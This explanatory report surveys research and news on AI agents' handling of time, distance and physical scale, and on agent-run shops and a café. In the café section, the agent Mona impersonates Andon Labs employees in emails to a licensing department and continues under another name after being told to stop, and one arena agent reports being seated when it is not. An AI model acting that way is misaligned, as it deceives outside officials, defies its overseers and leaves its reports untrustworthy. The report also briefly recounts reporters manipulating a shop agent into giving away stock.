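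One reason for the difference is feedback. An agent that sends an air conditioner an invalid command gets an error message and can try again. Among the four models that Seo and colleagues examined closely, more than 40% of successes at direct control involved recovering from such an error. When an agent schedules commands instead, the scheduling tool confirms only that it has registered them, and the agent gets no error message if they fail hours later.

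Seo and colleagues prompted the agent to review its schedule before and after the commands ran. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its failures on one kind of scheduling task and from none on another. When the system reported that the commands had failed, the agent recovered from between 55% and 67% of its failures.

A scheduled command can run correctly and still not achieve what the user wanted. Suppose a user wants the living room at 22°C by 18:00. The room is at 27°C, and the air conditioner cools it by 0.2 degrees a minute. If the agent schedules the air conditioner for 18:00, the tool confirms the booking and the machine starts on time, but the room is still at 27°C at the deadline. Cooling by five degrees takes 25 minutes, so the machine has to start by 17:35. The agent should also check the temperature partway through, for example at 17:45, when it should be 25°C. If a window is open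 and the room is still at 26.5°C, there is time to close the window or turn on a second machine.

Current agents still miss deadlines like this. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues reported results on their adaptation of SimuHome, which included 15 tasks with timing requirements. Opus 5 in Claude Code met all the timing requirements on 10 of them, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each did so on 8, a difference too small to rank the agents. In many of the failures, the agent had scheduled the commands, but a device was in the wrong state at a later check or the room was outside the target range at the deadline.

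The agents could check the simulated time and the status of every scheduled command. Their overall SimuHome scores were still between 92% and 95%. The scoring gives partial credit and weights timing at 20, compared with 45 for the outcome and 25 for safety, so an agent can miss several deadlines and get a nearly perfect score.

### When the world moves during the reasoning

Reasoning also takes time, so an observation can be out of date before the agent has finished thinking about it. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this with three simple video games that advanced one step each time the model generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen a move.

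An agent built on DeepSeek-R1 that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when each step allowed 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when each step allowed 4,000. In one game of Snake, the agent planned its moves from an early view of the board. The snake kept moving while the agent planned, and the outdated moves took the snake into a wall.

This happens even when the world moves slowly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, with one game step every six minutes, the same agent scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0 on the three games.

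Running two models side by side worked much better. One reasoned at length, while the other chose a move at every step, using the latest view of the game and whatever the first had written so far. This arrangement scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the real-time test. Neither model needed new training.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* that training can also help, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained one copy of the model on versions of Snake and Frogger (a game about crossing a busy road) that waited for each move. They then gave it a new Frogger task in which the traffic moved every 50 tokens. The model lost every game because a car hit the frog while it was still reasoning, not because it chose a bad move.

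Another copy practised on games that kept moving, slowly at first and then faster, and it received new observations while it was reasoning. It won 69% of games on the same task. Both copies began as the same text-trained model, so the difference came from how they had practised. A model has no reason to learn that thinking takes time if its environment always pauses until it acts.

The evidence comes from one small model in two-dimensional games, with time measured in tokens instead of seconds. The training method also depends on slowing the environment down at first, which developers can do in a simulator but not in a real kitchen or on a real road.

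## Can agents judge distance and physical size?

An agent that moves a robot has to judge distances at nearly every step, usually from camera images, while an agent that works in a terminal rarely needs to.

### Why one picture does not fix a distance

A single picture doesn't contain enough information to fix metric scale, meaning size or distance in real units such as metres. In a simple camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ has the height

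$$h = f\,\frac{H}{Z}$$

in the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both $H$ and $Z$ leaves $h$ the same. If $f$ is 500 pixels, a one-metre chair at a distance of 4 metres is 125 pixels tall in the picture, and so is a ten-centimetre toy chair at 40 centimetres.

A second picture from another position helps show how the objects are arranged, but it doesn't show their scale either. If the room and the camera's movement were both ten times smaller, the two pictures would look the same. The agent needs at least one length from somewhere else, such as the distance the camera moved, a reading from a depth sensor or the usual size of a familiar object. The text used to train language models contains a lot of information about usual sizes. An agent can work out how far away a door is by assuming it is about two metres high, but the answer will be wrong if the door is unusually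 small. A robot might also learn scale from its own movement, if its training lets it compare the steps it takes with how the view changes.

Suppose a robot faces a table 2 metres away and a fridge 4 metres away. An agent that puts them at 1.5 and 3 metres has made an error of scale, because both distances are too short by the same factor. This does no harm if the instruction is "go to the nearer one", but it matters a great deal if an arm has to reach for the fridge handle. An agent that puts the fridge nearer than the table has the order wrong. An agent that gets both distances right can still use the wrong reference frame, for example by calling the fridge "left" because it is on the left of the picture, when the user meant the left of a person facing the robot.

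### Distances that come out slightly short

*Seeing in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ActSpace-Bench, which has 994 questions about 72 real indoor scenes. The model starts with one photograph of a room and can take up to 40 steps to see others. Each step is either a turn or a move forwards, backwards or sideways. When the model has seen enough, it answers several questions, such as how far apart two objects are. After every step, the harness reports how far the model has moved and turned, which gives it a known length from which it can, in principle, work out the scale of the room.

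For 20 of the 23 models, the median estimate was shorter than the true distance. To check whether the models had missed something, Liu and colleagues also showed them the views along the shortest route that revealed every relevant object. This made the strongest models more precise, raising the share of estimates within 25% of the true distance from about 70% to 84% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But their median estimates stayed at about 0.95 of the true distance, so Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to errors in estimating scale rather than to missing views.

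A ratio of 0.95 is a small underestimate, equivalent to judging 4 metres as 3.8. Some of it might arise because ActSpace-Bench measures distance between the centres of objects, so a model that judges the gap between their nearest surfaces will give a smaller figure. In an example from *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (Grange and Glantz, 2026), a television and a picture on the wall are 3.34 metres apart at their centres and 3.2 metres at their closest points, a difference of about 4%.

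People also have trouble estimating these distances. Liu and colleagues had expert annotators answer some of the questions from the relevant views. Each estimate earned a tenth of a point for each of ten tolerances it met, from within 50% of the true distance down to within 5%. The annotators scored 65.0 out of 100 on distances, roughly what they would score if every estimate were off by 20%. They scored 98.1 on questions about which object was nearer or farther. The distance score doesn't show whether people also tend to underestimate distances.

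Among the models that explored for themselves, Opus 5.5 had the best distance score, 54.0, and it scored 87.5 on comparisons. The gap to the human score is weak evidence of a difference in measuring skill, because the annotators were given the right views and didn't have to find them. About one in seven of the distance questions were also unanswerable, because Liu and colleagues had removed every view of one of the objects. Opus 5.5 never declined to answer, so it couldn't have scored above about 85 on the distance questions. On a shared set of questions of all types, answered from the same kind of views, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1 and the annotators scored 82.5.

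The models' answers about which object was closer were also almost always consistent with the distances they gave. Liu and colleagues included linked questions to test this. For example, a model that puts the lamp 2 metres from the sofa and the desk 3 metres from it shouldn't then answer that the desk is closer. The six proprietary models contradicted themselves on at most 2.9% of these links. But they contradicted themselves on 10% to 37% of pairs of questions that swapped viewpoints, such as where the lamp is for someone at the sofa facing the desk, and then for someone at the desk facing the sofa.

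When Claude Sonnet 5.5 got a direction wrong despite having the relevant views, it was wrong on only one axis in 83% of cases, such as answering "front left" when the answer was "front right". Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the model had located the object but misaligned the reference frame. The strongest models mostly avoided this error once they had the right views, with direction error rates of 4% for Opus 5.5 and 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

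Some of the failures came from limited memory. The harness kept only the first picture and the eight most recent ones in the context. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.776 when the evidence was still in its context and 0.258 when it had dropped out. The lower score came from declining to answer 71% of the questions whose evidence had dropped out, and it scored 0.893 on the rest. Opus 5.5 fell only from 0.872 to 0.832.

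### Two similar errors that need different corrections

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called GeoProbe to separate errors in scale from errors in the shape of the scene, which an average error doesn't distinguish. Most of GeoProbe's 168 cases are computer-generated scenes in which the researchers can change the camera's movement, the objects' movement and the clues to scale. The test is part of the paper's Embodied Agent Arena, which tests ten models on 1,000 cases, from judging pictures to controlling simulated robots.

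For depth, meaning distance from the camera, the error is the average miss as a fraction of the true depth:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat d_i - d_i|}{d_i},$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the estimate and $d_i$ the true depth of point $i$. Huang and colleagues calculated this error twice, first for the raw estimates and then after multiplying all the estimates in a case by whichever single factor fitted the true depths best. An invented example shows what the second calculation adds:

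| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Raw error | Error after correcting the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth (metres) | 2 | 3 | 6 | | |
| Model A | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Dividing Model A's estimates by 0.7 corrects them all. Dividing Model B's estimates by 1.3 corrects objects 1 and 3 but puts object 2 at 1.6 metres, in front of object 1.

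Google's Gemini 4 Argon behaved somewhat like Model A, and the open model Qwen-397B more like Model B:

| Model | Raw error | Error after correcting the scale | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.299 | 0.065 | 78% |
| Qwen-397B | 0.312 | 0.203 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.104 | 0.038 | 63% |

Gemini 4's median estimate was too short in all 60 attempts, a much more consistent bias than expected from a raw error of 0.299. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate from the start and ordered 96.3% of pairs correctly.

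A user couldn't apply this correction directly, because it requires the true depths and a new factor for every case. But a robot with one reliable length in view, such as a laser reading to a wall, could use that length to rescale all of Gemini 4's other estimates. After the same rescaling, Qwen-397B's estimates would still be about 20% off on average.

Agents find it harder to tell whether an object has moved when the camera moves too. Astra and Gemini 4 detected every moving object when the camera stayed still. When the camera's view also changed a lot between pictures, Astra missed the object's movement in 26 of 50 attempts and Gemini 4 missed it in 37 of 50. Neither reported movement in objects that had stayed still, so they weren't guessing. They seem to have had trouble separating the object's movement from the camera's.

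### What happens when an agent acts on its estimate

A position that looks right in an image can be wrong in three dimensions. In one of the arena's tests, a model has to trace a path for an object through a scene. Astra's path started and ended in the right parts of the image in 35 of 56 cases, but in 21 of those 35 it failed a check on where the path started or ended in three dimensions. A point that appears to be on a shelf in the image may be in front of it or behind it, and a robot arm can't reach the right place without the correct depth.

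An agent can also answer questions about pictures well and still act poorly. Qwen-Max answered 68.9% of the arena's spatial questions correctly, almost the same as Astra's 69.4%. But it completed only 9.3% of the tasks that involved moving objects with a robot, compared with 41.8% for Astra. Some of its failures were due to syntax errors in its control code, which stopped its commands from running.

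An agent can move a robot's gripper precisely to its chosen point and still fail to pick up an object that is somewhere else. In one task, a DeepSeek model brought the gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of the point it had chosen above a ball. Four later checks still showed that the gripper was empty, and the ball had shifted from its original position. On the same task, Opus 5.5 confirmed that it had gripped the ball before moving on, and it put the ball in the bin.

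In one task from the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, an agent builds with Lego by controlling two simulated robot arms and inspecting the structure through a camera. The task needs precise placement and repeated checking. Bricks a few millimetres out of line overlap without locking together and can then slip or fall. Dai and colleagues found that the agents couldn't detect such small misalignments, even with pictures from several viewpoints.

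The agents also missed much larger changes. Opus 5, running in Claude Code, declared a recovery successful after the supporting bricks had moved by about 66 to 73 millimetres, and went on planning to build at their old position. The studs on a real Lego brick are 8 millimetres apart, so the supports were eight or nine studs from where the agent was about to place the next piece. GPT-6 Astra treated a drift of about 21 millimetres as minor settling and reused the old coordinates.

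These outcomes were less common than successful recoveries. Dai and colleagues counted two such cases and five recoveries out of ten for Opus 5, and one such case and four recoveries out of ten for Astra. In one recovery, Astra noticed that a support had fallen off the platform, fetched it, corrected the spacing and carried on. The counts are rough, as Opus 5's outcomes add up to more than ten cases.

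The agents may not have misjudged these distances by eye. An agent that reuses old coordinates may not have measured the new position, which is closer to relying on a stale observation than to misreading a picture. The harness also made a difference. Astra completed half of the Lego building cases in Codex but a tenth in Pi, another harness. The samples were small, but the model's training can't explain that gap.

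Agents can also assume that a command has worked when it hasn't. The Embodied Agent Arena has eight tasks in which a simulated person has to sit down, and none of the ten models completed any of them. In seven of the tasks, Gemini 4 got within 20 centimetres of the seat and gave the command to sit. In one of those seven, it said it was seated and then stopped, although it had failed the simulator's check for sitting. The reason can't be determined from the check, but the body may have been in the wrong place or at the wrong angle.

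### Robots in real rooms

In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let Anthropic's Fable 5 steer a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, through a laboratory and an office. The agent received pictures from one forward-facing camera and could walk forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The researchers designed the 31 episodes by hand to test particular abilities, and they warn against reading the results as a success rate.

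In two of the episodes, the robot started at the same spot and was told to leave through the door, turn left and walk to a cardboard figure. In one, it cleared the doorway before turning and reached the figure. In the other, it turned while its body was still in the doorway, and its rear caught on the edge of the wall. The camera sits at the front, so the view ahead was already clear. At a different doorway, the agent worked out that its rear had caught and freed itself with small turns, so it could reason about the length of its body but didn't do so every time.

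Another failure had more to do with the interface. The agent ordered a right turn of about 90 degrees, but the robot turned only about 11. The tool reported the requested turn instead of the actual one, so the agent headed in the wrong direction until someone stopped the run. With a heading error of 79 degrees, a robot that walks 5 metres ends up more than 6 metres from where it should be.

The same interface caused trouble in a simulator. In one of Opus 5.5's runs, the agent's view of a doorway was identical at steps 87 and 191, although the tool reported that every forward step had succeeded. The agent could have discovered the mismatch only by comparing images.

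The walking robot also lost track of things it had seen correctly. On one route, it was supposed to turn right after passing two pillars but turned after the third. In another episode, it correctly judged from a single view whether there was one bin or several, so the problem was more in keeping count as the view changed than in counting itself. In a third episode, it made a half-turn, went looking for a robot arm it had seen earlier, and stopped at a cart with a monitor on it.

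In simulated buildings, agents with this simple interface navigated well. On 100 episodes of a test in which the agent follows written directions, Opus 5.5 succeeded about 82% of the time, Fable 5.1 about 83%, and a human tester 94%. On a similar test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 89% of the time and the human tester 83%. The simulator removes part of the problem, because turns there don't stop short without warning.

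Models from 2025 had much more trouble with a real robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested them at Andon Labs on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and a laser scanner and could produce a map. Its job was to find a package of butter and bring it to someone. Across six tasks, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. Three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. Not all of that gap is spatial, because the models also did badly at waiting for a person to take the butter.

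One task limited each move to 4 metres, so the model had to divide a longer route into stages. Models repeatedly picked points on a straight line to the destination, ignoring the walls in between. Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded in three of its five attempts. Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed moves had let the robot drift around the corner until its destination, the kitchen, was less than 4 metres away.

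In another attempt, Opus 4.1 wanted a better view of some packages. It turned 45 degrees to the right and decided it had gone too far. It then turned 90 degrees to the left twice, ending up 135 degrees to the left of its starting direction, and wrote "I'm lost!". Turning 45 degrees to the left instead would have brought the packages back into view.

Stairs were a more serious problem. Some models tried to drive the robot down them until Sharrock and colleagues added to the instructions that the robot had wheels. After that the models avoided stairs, but in at least one case a model drove the robot closer to photograph the stairs as a warning, misjudged the last small movement, and sent it over the edge.

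### What measuring tools fix, and what they make worse

An agent doesn't have to judge distances by eye if its harness offers a tool that measures them. Grange and Glantz gave such tools to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. One tool finds an object in a photograph and draws a three-dimensional box around it, another places the boxes in a shared set of coordinates, and a third calculates a distance or size. The model only has to name the objects and call the tools in the right order.

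Grange and Glantz tried several programs for drawing the boxes, as well as the true boxes. They used the same ten-tolerance scoring as ActSpace-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the boxes | Distance between objects | Size of an object |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| OVMono3D | 0.26 | not tested |
| Cube R-CNN | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| WildDet3D | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| True boxes | 0.94 | 0.97 |

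The model used the tools almost perfectly when the boxes were right. With a poor detector, it would have done better by guessing. The best detector, WildDet3D, greatly improved the model's distance estimates but barely improved its size estimates, because the longest side of the detector's boxes was typically off by about 14%.

An error in the length of an object's box affects distance estimates less than size estimates. If two objects, each 0.5 metres long, lie in a line with their centres 3 metres apart, the gap between them is 2.5 metres. If both boxes are 14% too long, each object appears to be 0.57 metres long and the gap appears to be 2.43 metres, which is only about 3% too short.

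A tool can also make errors so large that a person would reject the result. Grange and Glantz tested another set of tools that combined two-dimensional bounding boxes with depth estimates. The typical miss was about a metre, but the worst was 10,187 metres, for objects in the same room. The average miss for that one tool was 29.8 metres, even though most of its answers were reasonable. An agent needs to check whether such a reading is possible before passing it on.

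Giving the model more information does not replace giving it a tool. When Grange and Glantz added the camera's technical data, including its focal length, to the instructions, the model's distance score fell from 0.46 to 0.17. The data could have helped the model determine the scale, but it would have had to do the geometry itself.

Tools helped most with questions about direction. Without them, the model was right 25.9% of the time, slightly below the 29.3% expected from guessing. With WildDet3D it was right 73.4% of the time. With the true boxes, the tools would have given the correct answer to every question, but the model scored only 80%, partly because it answered 23% of the questions from the pictures alone, without calling a tool.

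Clearer error messages also helped. The original messages reported only that a box was missing, and the model tended to repeat the same call. After Grange and Glantz rewrote the messages to name the missing step, tool errors in an 80-question test fell from 138 to 36 and the distance score rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

These gains may be smaller in other settings. The model was small, and stronger models judge distance better without tools. Grange and Glantz also used the objects' true positions to choose the clearest one or two photographs for the tools, while the model without tools was given all 16.

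Stronger agents had mixed results with a different aid, mapping tools that use a depth camera to estimate the agent's position and build a map as it moves. When Zhou and colleagues offered these tools to several models, success in the simulated buildings rose from 71% to 76% for Opus 5, hardly changed for Opus 5.5 and fell from 83% to 79% for Fable 5.1. Most of these figures come from a single run with the tools, so the smaller changes may be noise. Opus 5.5 did best, at 88%, when it could also choose between moving step by step and heading for points suggested by a separate program. A mapping tool might also have alerted the walking robot to its 11-degree turn, because such tools estimate movement from the camera's pictures instead of reporting the movement that was commanded.

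## What do agents get wrong when they run a real shop?

Running a shop requires most of the judgements discussed so far, and a single order often requires several. The agent has to choose a quantity, a price and a delivery time, and the goods have to suit a room it can't enter. Andon Labs, the company that tested the butter-fetching robot, has helped put agents in charge of three real businesses: a small shop in Anthropic's office, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

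Each of these is a single case, and no human manager ran a matching shop with the same budget in the same place. The cases are good evidence that agents make certain mistakes, but they don't show how agents compare with an inexperienced person. The mistakes people retell are also the funniest ones, which may not be the costliest.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Its instructions were to make a profit from a starting sum without letting the balance fall below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, talk to customers on Slack and send emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

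Claudius's instructions also included the shop's storage capacity, about 30 of each product, and a warning not to order far more. Claudius kept track of its stock and reordered when items ran low, but it had most of its trouble with prices.

One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes would cost, and sold them at a loss. The shop's value fell most sharply when it bought a large batch of them.

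Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If a snack cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3, the shop would earn 60 cents. With the discount, the snack would sell for $2.25 and the shop would lose 15 cents. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

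Claudius rarely raised a price when demand was high. It did so once, when it raised the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. That sale would have made $85 before delivery costs, as much as the 45-cent increase would bring in over 189 sales of the fruit.

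Claudius did better at other parts of the job. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

### New procedures in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the shop after Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the setup. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, took over as Claudius, and the business expanded to New York and London.

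When customers requested a new product in the first phase, Claudius tended to quote too low a price and too short a delivery time. In the second phase, its prompts required it to check both with its research tools before answering. This was one of the most effective changes, and Claudius's prices and quoted delivery times increased and became more realistic.

The harness also gave Claudius information and tools it had lacked. Its inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which makes it much easier to avoid selling below cost. Claudius could also send payment links to collect money before ordering anything, and set itself reminders.

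Claudius mostly stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin, but it still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The models, tools and prompts all changed over the same period, and Anthropic's employees had grown tired of haggling, so it is hard to tell how much each of these helped. Some of the tungsten cubes also became profitable, but this got much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

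Putting another agent in charge of Claudius helped much less. Anthropic appointed a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one gave up an item's full price rather than part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money despite Cash's management. Cash was built on the same model as Claudius, and a supervising agent built that way is likely to make the same misjudgments as the agent it supervises.

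A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, did better. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, was a much larger undertaking. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

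Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through email, a phone line and security cameras. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, it uses Google's Gemini Flash-Lite for speech, which is faster and cheaper but more easily confused. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

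It isn't entirely clear how much of the shop Luna runs. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own name, Luna reports making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited and concluded that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions, and a clerk who felt almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. People are therefore responsible for some of the shop's successes and failures.

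Luna's stock choices have been more odd than disastrous. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) gives one example, and The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna often reorders products that don't sell. Luna also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's list of countries.

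Luna also makes mistakes because it sees the shop through photographs. It has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up, though a person in the room could tell that it was fixed by nudging it with a foot.

By September 2026, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The balance alone is weak evidence of Luna's judgement, because the rent is $7,500 a month. If Andon Labs pays it from the same budget, five months of rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 fall. About an hour into a shift, one clerk had seen two customers, and neither had bought anything. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

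Luna also seems to keep better track of its money than its predecessors did. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that the earlier vending agents hadn't understood how close they were to bankruptcy and had kept buying.

### A café in Stockholm

The third business, Andon Café, opened on 18 April 2026 with an agent called Mona in charge, according to Business Today (2026). Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at first. Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, asking for new tools if it needed them. The budget was a little over $21,000, according to the Associated Press (2026).

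Mona did much of the opening work well. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised the barista jobs, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026). Mona also found income that a new café owner might have missed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on Andon Labs' own post of 4 May, reports that a customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee vouchers to give away. A startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

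In its first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659. When the Associated Press reported on it in May, sales had passed $5,700 and less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the budget had gone on one-off costs. Mona's first list of tasks included a $13,000 deposit, which would explain most of the drop if it came out of the same budget.

The later figures are harder to attribute to opening costs. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of the tokens Mona used matched or exceeded the café's revenue. If a typical purchase is 80 kronor, nine bring in 720 kronor, or about $76. On a day like that, token costs alone could use up all the revenue, leaving nothing for coffee, milk, rent or wages.

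A human manager would also cost more than $76 a day and might not have attracted any more customers. The result therefore does little to show that Mona manages badly, but it is good evidence that a café this quiet can't support even an unpaid manager.

### How long would 6,000 napkins last?

The café's best-known mistakes are its orders of 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Both numbers sound absurd for a small café, but large numbers of small things often do. A better measure is how many days the stock would last:

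$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{items in stock}}{\text{customers per day} \times \text{items per customer}}.$$

The takings give a rough idea of the number of customers. Over the first 14 days, 44,000 kronor comes to about 3,140 a day, or 39 customers at an assumed 80 kronor each. This is probably a little high, because the total may include the voucher and pastry deals. Suppose, then, that the café had 40 customers a day at first and 10 a day in November, and that each used two napkins:

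| | Opening weeks | November |
|---|---|---|
| Customers per day | 40 | 10 |
| Napkins used per day | 80 | 20 |
| Days that 6,000 napkins last | 75 | 300 |

If Mona should have ordered a month's supply, the right order at the opening rate was 2,400 napkins, and its forecast ratio was 6,000 / 2,400, or 2.5. At November's rate, a month's supply was 600 napkins, which makes the ratio 10.

Gloves depend more on the staff than on the customers. If the baristas together go through 20 a day, 3,000 gloves last 150 days.

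By this estimate, Mona ordered too much, but not wildly too much for the trade it had in its first weeks. Napkins and gloves are cheap and don't spoil, and wholesalers sell them in large packs. The main drawback is the storage space they take up, which matters in a tiny café. These orders don't prove that the agent has no sense of quantity.

Ordering mistakes are harder to recover from with food. According to the Associated Press, Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread, and unsold bread is worth little the next day. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones for the sandwiches kept spoiling. The café had no dish that used canned tomatoes, so even a small order would have been a mistake.

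Splitting an order can waste money even when the total quantity is right. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees.

### Missed bread orders

On other days the café had no bread because Mona had missed the bakery's daily deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also missed five deadlines with its main wholesaler in the period that Andon Labs' May post covers. Each time, it placed expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it.

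A supplier's deadline resembles the scheduling tasks in SimuHome, where agents did much worse when they received no report of a failure. If a bakery stops taking orders at two o'clock, the agent may get no message at that time. An agent that acts only when something new enters its context may then do nothing until a barista writes the next morning to ask where the bread is. A reminder at one o'clock would prompt it before the deadline. Claudius received a tool for setting reminders in Project Vend's second phase, but Anthropic doesn't report how much the tool helped by itself.

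### Eggs without a stove

In the café's first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. According to Andon Labs' post, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the baristas explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, and Mona suggested the high-speed oven. They then had to point out that the eggs would probably explode.

An order of 120 eggs would be reasonable for a café that served omelettes, but Mona had ordered for a typical café instead of the one it was managing. It had no information about a stove in its context and didn't check for one, so it had little to go on except what cafés usually have. Its second suggestion is a different kind of mistake, because by then it had the information that the kitchen had only the oven and still didn't account for what the oven would do to an egg.

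Claudius once misjudged its own physical abilities, promising to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode lasted from 31 March to 1 April 2025, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused it. In the second phase, when an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were.

### Work for people outside the shop

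Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit and included a sketch of the area outside the café. It had drawn the sketch without ever having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

The inadequate sketch cost the café almost nothing, so it wouldn't show up in the accounts, but someone at the police had to read it and reply. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. It also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Mona had a reason for this deception, so it belongs in a different category from the mistakes about bread.

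Willison objects that the police and suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment. He argues that a human should check an agent's outgoing messages and applications when they affect other people. Human applicants also send in poor sketches, and there is no count of how many corrections an ordinary new café asks of the authorities. But a person can step outside and look at the street before drawing it, whereas Mona would have had to ask a barista for a photograph.

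### Forgetting, pleasing, being tricked or not knowing the trade

Andon Labs attributes the café's ordering problems to forgetting. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told the Associated Press that once an old order drops out of the context window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

Forgetting fits some of the evidence well. An agent that can't see yesterday's order for gloves may order gloves again, and the boxes pile up although each order was sensible. Luna similarly wrote an attendance policy for its staff, lost track of it, and for months gave warnings and extra training to a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules. The policy was still in Luna's records, but nothing had prompted Luna to look for it, so a longer memory might not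 have helped.

Forgetting past orders can't explain why an agent would buy eggs for a kitchen without a stove, or why it would place a single order that is too large. If Mona bought all 6,000 napkins at once, it misjudged the quantity, but if it bought 1,000 on six occasions, it probably forgot its earlier orders. An estimate of daily use would help correct the first error, and a list of what is already on the shelf would help correct the second.

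Anthropic explains much of what went wrong in Project Vend differently. It suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree to requests. This accounts for the discounts, the giveaways and the CEO agent's refunds. It may also explain why Luna answered "no worries" when staff were late, and granted days off even when the shop then had to close. It does not explain the napkins, because no customer had asked for them. The failure to sell the Irn-Bru is also hard to explain this way, since an agent trying only to please the customer would have sold the drink, as would one trying only to make money.

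Some of the losses came from people who were trying to cause them. Anthropic's employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and one convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the CEO. Anthropic then handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot recounts. With such customers, the shop tested Claudius's resistance to manipulation as well as its business sense. But Claudius also lost money on metal cubes without being tricked, because it sold them to customers who wanted them without checking the cost.

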